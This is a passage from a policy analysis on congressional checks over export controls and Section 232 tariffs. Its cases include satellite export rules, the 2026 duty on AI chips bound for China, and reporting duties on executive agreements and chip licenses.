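A companion section required the Defense Department to monitor launches of American satellites abroad, at the exporter's expense, except in NATO countries and other major allied countries. Congress listed the activities to monitor, but the list did not match risk well. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) describes a case in Russia in which a satellite's manufacturer had to pay for guards for the special table that had held the satellite, even after workers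 had moved the satellite onto the rocket. But the law did not require anyone to monitor discussions between American and Russian engineers about adapting a Russian engine for a new American rocket.

According to the same assessment, satellites were the only goods with both civilian and military uses that a statute required the government to treat as weapons. For every other controlled item, the president could decide whether the State or Commerce Department's rules applied, and could ease controls as civilian use spread. No other country with a space industry controlled all commercial satellites this way. The two departments that conducted the assessment concluded that the law gave "no noticeable benefit to national security" for commonly available satellites. They acknowledged that such satellites could give a country new to space basic military communications or imaging, but thought Commerce's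 controls could manage that risk. They asked Congress to return the decision to the president.

Congress repealed the 1998 transfer of satellites to the Munitions List in the defense act for fiscal 2013, which was signed into law on January 2, 2013, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Law Clears Way for Satellites to be Removed from U.S. Munitions List*. The president had to determine that each removal from the list served national security, and notify Congress. The State Department's rule, published in the Federal Register (2014), took effect on November 10, 2014 for most of the affected items, after more than 15 years of strict treatment.

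The act barred exports of the transferred satellites and parts to China, North Korea and countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. According to the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, the president could lift the bar by making a "national interest" determination. Kevin Wolf, who ran the reform as an assistant secretary of commerce, later described the China embargo as Congress's condition for the whole change.

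### The dispute over market share

American satellite makers blamed the 1998 law for a collapse in their share of the world market, and the figures for it vary widely. An industry column in Via Satellite (2000) compared contracts for geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and carry much of the world's commercial communications. The U.S. Air Force's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) counted revenue and satellites launched. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* estimated the market share of commercial satellite makers. Breaking Defense reported the steepest fall, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

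| What the figure measures | US share before | US share after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contracts for geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (January–July 2000) | Via Satellite |
| Revenue from building satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) | U.S. Air Force |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) | U.S. Air Force |
| Geostationary communications satellites launched | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) | U.S. Air Force |
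| Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (by about 2005) | The Space Review |
| Space commerce | about 70% | under 30% (2008) | Breaking Defense |

Some of these drops are weak evidence about the law. Seven months of contracts are a small sample. American companies built most of the large groups of low-orbit satellites launched in the late 1990s, which raised the earlier shares. The count of geostationary launches excludes those satellites and shows a fall of ten percentage points.

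There is direct evidence that the rules cost companies some sales. Companies told the Air Force's researchers that they had lost $2.35 billion in foreign orders between 2003 and 2006, mainly because licensing took so long. The State Department denied fewer than 1 percent of applications. The companies wanted looser rules and the figure is their own estimate, but the Space Review essay names customers who went elsewhere, including Arabsat, which in 2003 gave orders for two satellites to the European builder Astrium instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin. Alcatel, a French company, advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, and its market share rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004.

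Hoffner, writing for the same think tank that Breaking Defense had cited, disputes that the law caused the decline. The telecommunications crash of 2001 hurt American companies badly, and European governments were building up their own industries anyway. The industry's figures count revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, so many of the satellites behind the high shares of 1996 to 1998 were ordered while the State Department was still in charge. The American share had nearly recovered by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, with the strict rule still in force. The former export control official William Reinsch had told Via Satellite, in *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), that the lost share was gone permanently.

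The recovery is hard to reconcile with Reinsch's view, or with claims that the law crippled the industry. It does not prove the law harmless, because the American share might have been higher without it, and the 1998 act added monitoring that earlier exporters had not faced. Most likely, American companies lost orders from friendly customers for several years because of the law, but the law explains only part of the decline. The case for repeal did not depend on the exact size of these losses, because the departments responsible for security had found little benefit to justify them.

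### The drafter's choices

A drafter must first decide whether to define the controlled goods by a number or a description. A number is easy for an exporter to apply, but it becomes outdated as technology improves, and companies can design products to fall just below it, as Nvidia did with the H20. Laws that define AI models by the computing power used to train them have the same problem. A description such as "all satellites" has no threshold to design around, but it also covers parts and models that anyone can buy elsewhere. If Congress does use a number, the MTOPS episode suggests letting the agency openly replace the unit of measurement, provided the new unit does not loosen the control.

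Someone must also be able to change the rule. The president could change the computer rule after sending a report, without a vote in Congress. Only Congress could change the satellite rule, which it left in place for well over a decade. The computer law's list of countries offers a compromise. The president could add a country at once but had to wait 120 days after reporting to Congress before removing one. Congress also barred the president from removing nuclear powers outside NATO, including China and Russia. But the president could still weaken the controls on those countries by raising the performance threshold. A drafter who wants to restrict sales to China therefore has to protect both the list of countries and the performance threshold.

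How long Congress should protect the limits depends on how fast the product improves. The AI OVERWATCH Act would freeze its chip thresholds for at least 24 months, whereas presidents raised the computer threshold nearly tenfold in the two years to January 2002. Much of that increase reflected policy as well as technology, but it shows how quickly officials can come to regard a limit as obsolete. A freeze that expires after a few years gives Congress a reason to revisit the number, which it might not find time to do if the freeze were permanent. Congress can also let the agency tighten controls during the freeze but not loosen them. That protects against a repeat of the increases in the computer threshold, though not against the excessive caution of the satellite rule.

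A waiver lets the president handle cases the drafter did not foresee. The satellite transfer had none, so the State Department had to license a satellite for Canada as a weapon. A waiver's wording determines how much discretion the president has. Under the 2013 satellite act, the president need only find that an export to China is in the national interest. Section 40 of the AECA, which bans arms exports to state sponsors of terrorism, has a stricter waiver. Khawam notes that the president must notify Congress and determine that the sale is "essential to the national security interests of the United States."

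## Tying the power to findings and deadlines

A statute can let the executive choose the limits but require officials to establish certain facts first. ECRA requires no such finding for chip exports, but Section 232, the import statute, does. Congress has also set deadlines for almost every step of the Section 232 process. Presidents have used the statute on oil, steel and now AI chips, so it is a good test of whether a required finding restrains a president who has already decided what to do.

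### The investigation and its clocks

Any agency head or interested party can ask the commerce secretary to investigate whether imports of a product threaten national security, and the secretary can also open an investigation without a request. The secretary must consult the Defense Department but is required to hold public hearings only where "appropriate".

The table applies the time limits in *Title 19* of the U.S. Code to the semiconductor investigation. Commerce opened that investigation on April 1, 2025, according to *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, an alert from the law firm White & Case.

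| Step | Time allowed | Semiconductors |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to the president | 270 days | 265 days |
| The president decides whether to agree and what to do | 90 days | 23 days |
| The president puts the action into effect | 15 days | 1 day |
| The president sends Congress written reasons | 30 days after deciding | Due by February 13, 2026 |
| Any negotiations produce an agreement | 180 days after deciding | Due by July 13, 2026 |

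Commerce reported with five days to spare, while the president took about a quarter of the time he had to decide. The deadlines may have hurried Commerce, but they restrained no one, because Congress wrote them to speed officials up. Investigations had no time limit until 1975, when Congress set one of a year. In 1988 it cut the limit to 270 days and gave the president deadlines as well. A drafter who wants to slow the executive down needs to require a minimum wait, as the 1997 computer law did.

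The 180-day limit can even help a president who wants tariffs. If he chooses to negotiate and has no effective agreement by then, the section requires him to take whatever other action he deems necessary or publish his reasons for taking none.

If the secretary finds no threat, the president has no authority to act under the section. But the president can fire the secretary, and the statute sets a low bar for finding a threat. It does not define "national security", and it tells officials to consider unemployment, lost tax revenue and lost skills caused by foreign competition. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Protectionism or National Security* concludes that almost any import can qualify as a threat. It also says the first Trump administration kept key findings from Congress and the public, such as those in a report on car imports. Commerce must publish the parts of each report that are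 neither classified nor proprietary, but the section sets no deadline.

### How courts have read the section

The Supreme Court upheld a broad reading of the president's power to "adjust" imports in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976). President Ford had raised license fees on imported oil in January 1975, after an investigation of about ten days without public hearings. States and utilities argued that the power covered quotas but not charges. The justices unanimously disagreed. They also rejected the argument that Congress had delegated too much, partly because the president could act only after the required finding and only as far as he thought necessary to remove the threat.

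*Algonquin* was decided before the president had any deadlines, so it could not settle what happens when he misses one. The Court also said that approving a fee on imported oil did not mean approving every measure with a remote effect on imports, a reservation that mattered later.

An appeals court considered the deadlines in *Transpacific Steel v. United States* (2021). President Trump had imposed a 25 percent duty on steel in March 2018, within the time allowed. In August he doubled it for Turkey alone, seven months after Commerce's report and well past the combined 105 days of the 90-day and 15-day deadlines. An importer sued for a refund and won in the Court of International Trade, which held that the president needed a new investigation for a late increase.

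The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed that ruling by two votes to one. The majority read "action" to include a plan that the president carries out and adjusts over time. It reasoned that Congress set the deadlines to make presidents start promptly, not to end their power to adjust later. Judge Jimmie Reyna, dissenting, thought this made the deadlines meaningless. The majority left open challenges to increases based on outdated findings, but in 2023 the same court let the president extend the steel duties to products such as nails long after the deadlines had passed.

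Together, the two cases require the executive to make a finding before it acts, but the finding only weakly limits what it does afterward. A drafter can close that gap by giving each finding an expiry date and requiring a new one before the executive raises a duty or extends it to other goods.

### The oil import fee of 1980

Congress has defeated one Section 232 action outright. In March 1980 President Carter announced a fee of $4.62 a barrel on imported crude oil to reduce consumption, and he issued the proclamation on April 2. Companion rules would have moved the cost onto gasoline, raising its price by about 10 cents a gallon whether it was made from foreign or American oil.

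A new tax law added a disapproval clause to Section 232 that same day, according to the dates in the U.S. Code. Under the clause, a presidential action on oil imports ends if Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. The clause bars amendments to the resolution and names the committees that receive it, but it sets no deadline for those committees and gives members no way to force a vote. Because the president can veto the resolution, the clause adds little to Congress's existing power to pass a law.

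Gasoline dealers challenged the fee in court. On May 13, two days before drivers were due to start paying, Judge Aubrey Robinson of the federal district court in Washington blocked it in *Independent Gasoline Marketers Council v. Duncan*. He concluded that a charge on all gasoline affected imports too indirectly to count as adjusting them. *Algonquin* had left that kind of case open. The administration appealed.

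Congress acted before the appeal was decided, without using its new disapproval clause. It put a section canceling the fee into a bill to extend the federal debt limit, which the Treasury needed to keep borrowing. Carter vetoed the bill on June 5. The House overrode him the same day and the Senate the next, by votes usually given as 335 to 34 and 68 to 10. Both totals would have met the two-thirds requirement even with every member present. On June 19 Carter formally rescinded the fee, retroactive to March 15.

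Presidents usually win veto fights over delegated power, and the circumstances help explain this exception. Members were voting five months before an election on a price increase that every driver would notice. A judge had already found the fee unlawful, so opposing it did not look like undermining national security. Sustaining the veto would also have left the Treasury without the debt limit extension. Five years earlier, Ford had vetoed a bill to suspend his power to charge oil import fees, and Congress did not override him.

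The 1980 vote canceled one proclamation but left the power in place. In March 1982 President Reagan used it to ban imports of Libyan crude oil, and the ban was still in force at the end of 1983.

Congress wrote Section 232's disapproval clause with oil in mind, and when it rewrote much of the section in 1988, it left the clause limited to petroleum. No such clause covers chips, so opponents of a chip duty need an ordinary bill, which congressional leaders can keep off the floor. Senators met a similar obstacle in September 2026. *Why the Senate won't vote to repeal new Canada tariffs* (Everett, 2026) explains that President Trump had based new duties on Canada on a nearly century-old law that gives individual senators no way to force a vote.

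### From a share of revenue to an import duty

The January 2026 duty on advanced chips grew out of an attempt to charge for permission to export them. In August 2025, soon after the administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales in return for export licenses. President Trump said he had originally asked for 20 percent. The government published no regulation on the arrangement, and the White House press secretary said the Commerce Department was still working out its legality.

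Requiring companies to offer 15 percent of their sales to get a license raised two obvious legal objections. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any ...", and ECRA forbids fees for submitting, processing or considering a license application. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it was a percentage of the cargo's value and did not match the cost of the services the exporter used. A 15 percent share of sales has the same problem. The government's best defense was that the companies had agreed to pay, so the payment was not a tax. That is hard to argue when the companies needed to offer the payment to get a license.

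When President Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, he raised the government's share to 25 percent, and officials said it would be collected as an import tax. The chips come from Taiwan and, under the BIS rule of January 2026, must be tested in the United States before they go to China. The government can therefore tax them on entry without formally taxing exports or charging for a license.

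The proclamation appears as the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The duty applies only to chips within two narrow bands of performance:

- **Lower band:** total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500, and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second.
- **Upper band:** total processing performance between 20,800 and 21,100, and memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

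White & Case infers that the duty targets Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which BIS had just made easier to sell to China. Nvidia's Blackwell chips exceed both bands. The exemptions for domestic use cover data centers, startups, research, public bodies, repairs, consumer products and industry, so few uses of a covered chip in the United States incur the duty.

The last piece is a ban on "drawback", the refund importers can normally claim when they re-export goods. Nvidia could otherwise have recovered nearly all the duty once the chips left for China, so the ban makes the duty work much like a charge on the export. Troutman Pepper Locke's *From Chips to Minerals* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the duty as an apparent condition for letting a major American company keep selling in China.

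### Does the duty fit the finding?

According to the proclamation, Commerce found that the United States depends on foreign chips. The country uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the ones it needs, and its weapons, power grids and hospitals rely on semiconductors. A duty that followed from this finding would apply to chips that Americans use.

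The duty falls on chips that are only passing through the United States. The secretary dealt with this mismatch in the finding, which concludes that AI chip imports threaten security "when such importation does not contribute to the buildout" of the American technology supply chain. The president's remedy has the same qualification, so it matches the finding on paper. But the chips enter the country because the government requires them to be tested there, and sending them directly from Taiwan to China would remove the import without making the United States any less dependent on foreign chips.

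Customs data show that the duty affects little of the dependence. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that importers paid little or no duty on $143.2 billion of computer processing units brought into the United States in the first half of 2026. Few of the chips the duty targeted were shipped either. In July, Kessler described H200 exports to China as "minimal."

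The administration can argue that the section leaves the remedy to the president's judgment, and that the duty is a charge for the privilege of using American territory and technology. Its strongest legal argument rests on the duty's form, because Customs collects the money when goods enter, under a statute that *Algonquin* read to allow charges on imports. The export clause also permits a general tax on goods that happen to be exported later.

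Opponents can answer that the clause forbids taxing goods because they are headed abroad, and that the exemptions single out those goods. They can also revive the argument that succeeded in 1980, that the charge is not really about imports. These arguments seem strong enough to make the duty vulnerable, but a court has to hear them, and the companies with the clearest standing to sue also want the licenses.

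A drafter could prevent much of this by requiring that a remedy reduce the threat the executive found, and by barring it from treating goods imported only for testing as a threat. Congress could also extend ECRA's fee ban to any payment the executive requires for a license, whichever agency collects it.

### Wider tariffs held in reserve

Although the duty covers only two or three products, the finding covers all semiconductors, the machines that make them and goods that contain them. The proclamation describes a second phase in which the president may impose "significant" tariffs on that whole range, with relief for companies that invest in American production. In it, the president also claims the power to adopt a plan of action "with adjustments over time", a theory the court accepted in *Transpacific*. On that theory, the president can widen the duty without another investigation, even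 though the 105 days ended on April 6, 2026.

So far the president has mostly threatened to do so. Commerce had to give him an update by July 1 on chips used in American data centers, and that update could lead him to remove the chips' exemption. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, reported in late August that the update had not been published, although the proclamation only required Commerce to give it to the president.

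That month's article cites a study by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies that would pay the duty. The study estimated that ending the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. Around the same time, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* relayed a report that the exemption might end.

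In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that a broad semiconductor tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). In December, after a groundbreaking ceremony at TSMC's Arizona site, President Trump warned that companies without American factories could face duties of up to 300 percent. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) describes the pressure on South Korea's two big memory chip makers.

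The clearest expansion so far concerns a raw material. On August 6 the president signed a proclamation imposing a 15 percent duty on products made from polysilicon, the purified silicon used in chips and solar panels, according to The Korea Times' *Trump signs proclamation imposing 15% tariff on polysilicon derivative products* (2026). The duty came from a separate Section 232 investigation.

In November the US Trade Representative proposed duties of up to 25 percent on South Korean goods under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which targets unfair foreign practices. It named semiconductors as a leading example of excess capacity but left them out of the duties because Section 232 already covers them, as An (2026) reported in South Korea's *Electronic Times*. A narrow Section 232 duty can thus exempt a whole industry from another tariff until the president decides to widen the Section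 232 duty.

If the president ends the data center exemption, the politics could begin to resemble those of 1980. The present duty falls on two companies and their Chinese customers, who have no representation in Congress. A duty on servers would reach American cloud companies and eventually anyone who pays for computing.

### Bills to require approval

Members of Congress have tried for years to add a congressional vote to Section 232. Republican Senator Bob Corker's bill of June 2018 would have required a joint resolution of Congress to approve each tariff, including the steel and aluminum duties already in force. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, described his failed attempts to attach it to other legislation, such as the farm bill.

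Wallner and Wallach explain in *R Sheet on Section 232 Reform* that by 2019 two leading proposals offered different kinds of check. The Trade Security Act would have given Congress a protected procedure for resolutions to undo a president's action. The Bicameral Congressional Trade Authority Act would have required congressional approval, and only an approval requirement lets a simple majority stop the president.

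The approval bill has come back several times. The 2021 version would have given Congress 60 days to review a proposal and an expedited vote on it, and would have covered actions from the previous four years, according to WisPolitics' *Reps. Kind, Gallagher and Beyer Introduce the Bicameral Congressional Trade Authority Act*. The current House version, H.R. 1903, would also tighten the finding by requiring that imports be "a substantial cause" of a threat to national security, according to the text on Congress.wiki. A chip duty aimed at goods in transit would be hard to justify under that standard. The president would also have to send Congress a report on the proposed action before taking it.

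Democratic Senator Ron Wyden's Congressional Trade Powers Reform Act, introduced on July 22, 2026, goes further. It would require approval for tariffs under Section 232 and two other trade laws and abolish two more tariff powers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Legislative Update*. A new joint congressional committee would supervise trade policy. The Senate Finance Committee (2026) lists endorsements from the center-left Progressive Policy Institute and the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes. In March, Wyden had also proposed an amendment requiring Commerce to publish its past Section 232 reports within a day of enactment (Congress.wiki, 2026).

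These bills have drawn support from both parties, but none has become law. In *A Decade of Bipartisan Attempts at Tariff Reform*, Smitson and Lincicome (2026) call reform good politics but doubt that today's congressional Republicans agree. Recent votes justify their doubt. In September 2026, Congress approved a Russia sanctions bill that gave the president more tariff power (DeLuca 2026, *Congress Voted to Expand Presidential Tariff Power*).

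## Requiring reports to Congress

Congress can require reports much more easily than it can require the president to get its approval. A reporting requirement leaves the decision with the president, so he has little reason to veto the bill.

Some reports, such as BIS's annual report and the regular updates under IEEPA, are due on a schedule. Committees can use them to notice patterns they could not see in any single decision, such as a rising share of approvals for one country.

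Other reporting deadlines begin when the president makes a decision. He must give Congress written reasons for a decision under Section 232, and he must report emergency declarations. Members learn of the decision while they can still respond, and the executive has to commit to a stated reason.

A statute can also require officials to submit a report or certification before they act, as the 1997 computer law did. This is meant to make them check the facts first. They have a good reason to submit it on time because they cannot use the power until they do. The executive usually faces no consequences for a late annual report or statement of reasons.

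### Fifty years of reports on foreign agreements

The best evidence on compliance comes from foreign policy. Presidents make most international commitments through executive agreements, which bind the United States without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. In 1969 Congress created a subcommittee that discovered military aid and base agreements that Congress had not known about. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 then required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of each agreement within 60 days after it took effect. After *Chadha*, Congress removed legislative vetoes from many of the statutes that authorize these agreements, and reporting became the main check on the agreements.

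In *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020) tested how well that check worked. They sued the State Department under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 5,689 cover memos that the department had sent to Congress with unclassified agreements between January 1989 and January 2017. Each memo names an agreement and usually cites the law that authorized it.

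The researchers compared the memos with public and commercial collections of agreements. HeinOnline, a subscription database, held 2,027 agreements for which they had no memo. They checked a random sample of 92 to see whether the law required the executive to report them. About 20 percent were treaties, 9 percent were nonbinding and 2 percent only carried out earlier agreements. Perhaps another 20 percent were too minor to count. Even with these generous exclusions, the executive should have reported about half of the 2,027, or roughly a thousand agreements.

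Congress may have received some agreements for which the study found no memo. The State Department had certified that it handed over everything, but a government lawyer later told the researchers that officials had misfiled some records, including one about the 2014 agreement that kept nearly 10,000 American troops in Afghanistan.

The evidence of delay is firmer because it comes from the department's own notes, which mark about 40 percent of the agreements reported between 2006 and 2013 as late. At one point in the early 2000s, the office responsible had only two lawyers. A lawyer there discovered that nobody had sent Congress the classified agreements for at least a couple of years. Former officials blamed overwork, not concealment.

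The memos also explained the president's authority poorly. A department rule has required "a precise citation of legal authority" since 1981. Hathaway and colleagues spent two years rating about 1,000 authorities on a five-point scale, then gave each memo the rating of the highest-rated authority it cited.

| Strongest authority cited | Memos | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly permits international agreements | 2,521 | 44.3% |
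| Permits negotiation, aid or cooperation, but not expressly an agreement | 1,799 | 31.6% |
| Gives no arguable power to make an agreement | 983 | 17.3% |
| The Constitution only | 374 | 6.6% |
| None | 12 | 0.2% |

The authority officials cited most often in the third group, 571 times, only describes the secretary of state's duties. Other memos cited the entire 285-page Foreign Assistance Act for subjects as different as radar data and South Africa's health care system.

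These figures measure the quality of the citations and do not show that the agreements were illegal. Three-quarters of the 983 memos also cited the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution, which may have been enough to authorize the agreements. The rating was lenient, though, because it did not depend on whether a statute covered the particular agreement. When the researchers checked 93 of the agreements with the best rating, the top-rated authority covered the agreement in 76 percent of cases. In most of the others, a different authority cited in the same memo covered it.

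Congress had not noticed any of this. Former committee staff said they had no time to review the memos carefully, and none had checked whether a citation supported the agreement. One current government lawyer told the researchers that staff depend on think tanks and advocacy groups to flag problems. Those groups could not read the memos because the department did not publish them.

### Tightening the rules

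Congress had tried to fix the delays before. In 1978 it required the president to submit an annual report explaining why other reports were late.

Congress went further in the defense act for fiscal 2023. Since September 2023, the State Department has had to send Congress a monthly list of international agreements, reporting each one when officials conclude it and again when it takes effect. The department must describe the legal authority for each agreement and publish its text within 120 days. The new rules also cover nonbinding commitments that could significantly affect foreign policy.

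GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) examined the 311 agreements and nonbinding commitments that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. The department reported 90 of them late, by an average of 2.3 monthly cycles. The late share was higher in 2006–2013, when the deadline was tighter, so reporting has probably improved, although some of the improvement may have come before the reform. The department still missed the publication deadline about half the time. It did not ask other agencies for the legal authority behind their nonbinding commitments. Instead, according to the Cato Institute, it gave Congress one blanket statement about the president's power to represent the nation.

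The law also exempts nonbinding commitments made under military or intelligence authorities. In response to a lawsuit, the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements. Duncan Hollis, a law professor at Temple University whom Cato quotes, thinks compliance has "only gotten worse" since the period GAO studied.

### The report on car imports

The Commerce Department gave President Trump its Section 232 report on car imports on February 17, 2019. In May he agreed with its finding that the imports threatened national security, but ordered trade talks instead of a tariff. Commerce kept the finished report confidential while the talks continued. Section 232 sets no deadline for publication, so Congress set one in a spending law that Trump signed on December 20, 2019. The law gave Commerce 30 days to publish the report, except for any classified material, which was to go to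 Congress.

When Trump signed the law, he wrote that he would apply such provisions consistently with his constitutional authority to control information. On January 17, two days before the deadline, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice, concluded that he could order Commerce to withhold the report. It relied on executive privilege, the president's constitutional power to keep some communications confidential.

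The Justice Department's *Publication of a Report to the President* (2020) treats the report as confidential advice from a Cabinet secretary and as part of an unfinished presidential decision. It says publication could weaken American negotiators. The opinion accepts that Congress might have a legitimate interest in reading the report eventually. It also cites advice from January 1981 that the executive could withhold its deliberations over President Carter's gasoline fee from a House subcommittee.

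The argument about candid advice was weaker for this report than for an ordinary memo. Congress had created the report and required Commerce to publish it, so the officials who wrote it had little reason to expect secrecy. The argument about negotiations had also weakened, since the 180 days allowed for an agreement had run out in November.

Commerce missed the deadline. Republican Senator Pat Toomey said the department was "willfully violating federal law", according to Cause of Action (2020), a legal group that was suing for the report. The department did not release the report until 2021, under President Biden. In 2025, President Trump relied on the same investigation to impose a 25 percent duty on imported cars.

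Congress put the publication requirement in a spending law, where it had the most leverage, but did not make any funding or authority conditional on compliance. Trump could therefore sign the law and receive the money without releasing the report.

### The census citizenship question

In another dispute from the same years, the Commerce Department did report to Congress, but gave a reason that turned out to be false. The Census Act requires the commerce secretary to tell Congress years in advance what a census will ask. Secretary Wilbur Ross told Congress that the Justice Department had requested a citizenship question to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. States sued to stop the question, and records produced in the case showed that Commerce had prompted the Justice Department to make the request. In 2019 the Supreme Court concluded that the stated reason appeared contrived, and the census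 went ahead without the question.

Commerce's internal records exposed the administration, though Dreeben and colleagues credit the reporting requirement. The report helped by committing Ross to one public explanation, which the states could then compare with the records.

The states could also rely on a law that lets courts reject an agency's decision if its reasoning does not hold up. ECRA exempts export control decisions from such review. A false reason in a report on chip licenses would therefore be harder to expose in court, and Congress would have to check the reason some other way.

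### What Congress can learn about chip licenses

Congress has unusually good access to export records, though the public does not. Under ECRA, BIS must keep license applications confidential unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing them serves the national interest. The rule protects exporters, whose competitors could otherwise use the applications to learn about their customers, quantities and prices.

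BIS cannot cite confidentiality to withhold these records from Congress. It must give them to a committee with jurisdiction if the chair or senior minority member asks. Members may not publish confidential material unless the full committee decides that keeping it secret would be contrary to the national interest. The minority party can therefore obtain the records on its own, but it needs votes from the majority to publish them.

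In October 2021, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures for licenses that BIS had approved between November 2020 and April 2021 for suppliers to two Chinese companies, the telecommunications and chip company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The licenses were worth about $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and $42 billion for SMIC's. Both buyers were on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations subject to export restrictions. These values were upper limits on shipments, since a company with a license need not ship anything.

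In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released what it called the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history. Besides the chips for Tencent and Alibaba, BIS had approved 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Together the four companies accounted for 31 percent of the approved chips.

Individual applications revealed problems that totals would have hidden. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), the committee said every application rated the risk of diversion as "low". Nvidia named two firms in its applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, that chairman Brian Mast called suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had found their offices empty.

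The same records allow a more favorable reading of BIS. It approved only about one in four of the chips that companies had asked to sell, and the Pentagon added some buyers to its list of alleged Chinese military companies only after BIS had cleared their licenses. The records describe licensing as of May 11, six months before their release, so they do not show how many chips eventually reached China. Two days before the release, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from sales of the H200 and related chips in China, which gave investors more recent information on deliveries than the license records did.

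### The 2025 transparency law

Until 2025, committees had to ask for most export licensing information. That August, President Trump signed the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), which requires an annual report to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. ArentFox Schiff's *Bill Requiring Commerce to Report Export License Application Information to Congress Proceeds* interprets the law as a response to the belief that BIS was approving many sales to restricted Chinese companies despite a presumption of denial.

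For each application, BIS must name the applicant and the buyer, describe the item, estimate its value and state the decision. It must also list its inspections of buyers and the results. Only the overall statistics can be made public, but exporters still worry about leaks. A lawyer quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025) warned that a company could sue after a leak, but that its reputation would already have been harmed.

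Committees could already request all of this information, as the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out, but BIS must now provide it without being asked.

However, the law covers a buyer only if it is located in a country under a US arms embargo and is on either the Entity List or BIS's Military End-User List. The Pentagon's list is separate, so the annual report can leave out the licenses for Tencent and Alibaba unless BIS has also put those companies on one of its own lists. It can also leave out licenses for a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia, because Malaysia is not under an embargo.

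The first report was due by August 19, 2026, but it is unclear whether BIS delivered it. The law does not require anyone to announce the report's arrival or publish its statistics. It also makes the requirement "subject to the availability of appropriations", which BIS could use to justify a delay. The records that the House committee released in November probably came from a separate request, since they describe the situation in May.

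### Writing a reporting duty that works

The drafter has to decide who will receive the report and who will read it. The 2025 law names two committees. The rules for foreign agreements add the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate, so a committee chair friendly to the administration cannot be the only one who knows a report is missing. Congress also required GAO to review compliance with those rules every three years for nine years. GAO has time to read the reports, which the committee staff in Hathaway and colleagues' study did not.

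BIS could also release a public version of its reports, giving quarterly totals of chips requested, approved and shipped, by model and country, without naming customers. It could add the names a year or two later, when they matter less to competitors.

Congress should specify each report's contents as a table with fixed columns. For chips, it should add four items to the 2025 law's list: the number of chips approved, the number delivered, the diversion risk as rated by both the applicant and BIS, and any objection from the Defense, State or Energy Departments. Broad instructions to "explain" or "justify" led to the thin reports on computer exports and the citations to a 285-page statute. Facts about a shipment are also harder to withhold than a secretary's recommendation to the president, although the executive might still claim privilege over the departments' objections.

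Even a well-designed report may arrive late if officials face no penalty for delay. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)* says that Congress barred spending on agreements the executive had not reported in time, in 1988 and 1989 and again from 2005 to 2007. Those bars ended as soon as the executive sent the agreement, so officials could report late and lose little. The Cato Institute suggests automatically barring funds for any agreement reported late until Congress votes to lift the bar.

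Because Congress has little influence over chip licenses through funding, it could instead bar BIS from approving new licenses for advanced chips to China while a report is overdue. This provision should survive *Chadha* because the suspension would follow from the statute, without another vote in Congress. If Section 232 had included a similar condition during the car dispute, Trump could have kept the report confidential, but he could not have imposed a duty on cars until Commerce published it.

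Suspension would let an official who opposed the sales block them by withholding the report, and a short-staffed bureau might miss a deadline by accident. Either would hurt exporters. Congress can limit the harm by allowing a short grace period, leaving existing licenses in force and applying the rule only to a few destinations. It also needs to keep BIS from ending a suspension with an empty report. *Chadha* prevents Congress from letting a committee decide whether a report is good enough. A court could decide, and would find it much easier to check whether BIS had filled in every column than to judge whether an explanation was adequate.

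## Requiring notice and time for a vote

Beyond asking for reports, Congress can require the executive to give notice of a planned action and then wait, so that members have time to vote against it. The Arms Export Control Act (AECA) has applied this process to large foreign arms sales for about fifty years, and supporters of a similar check on AI chips have borrowed the design.

### How the arms sale process works

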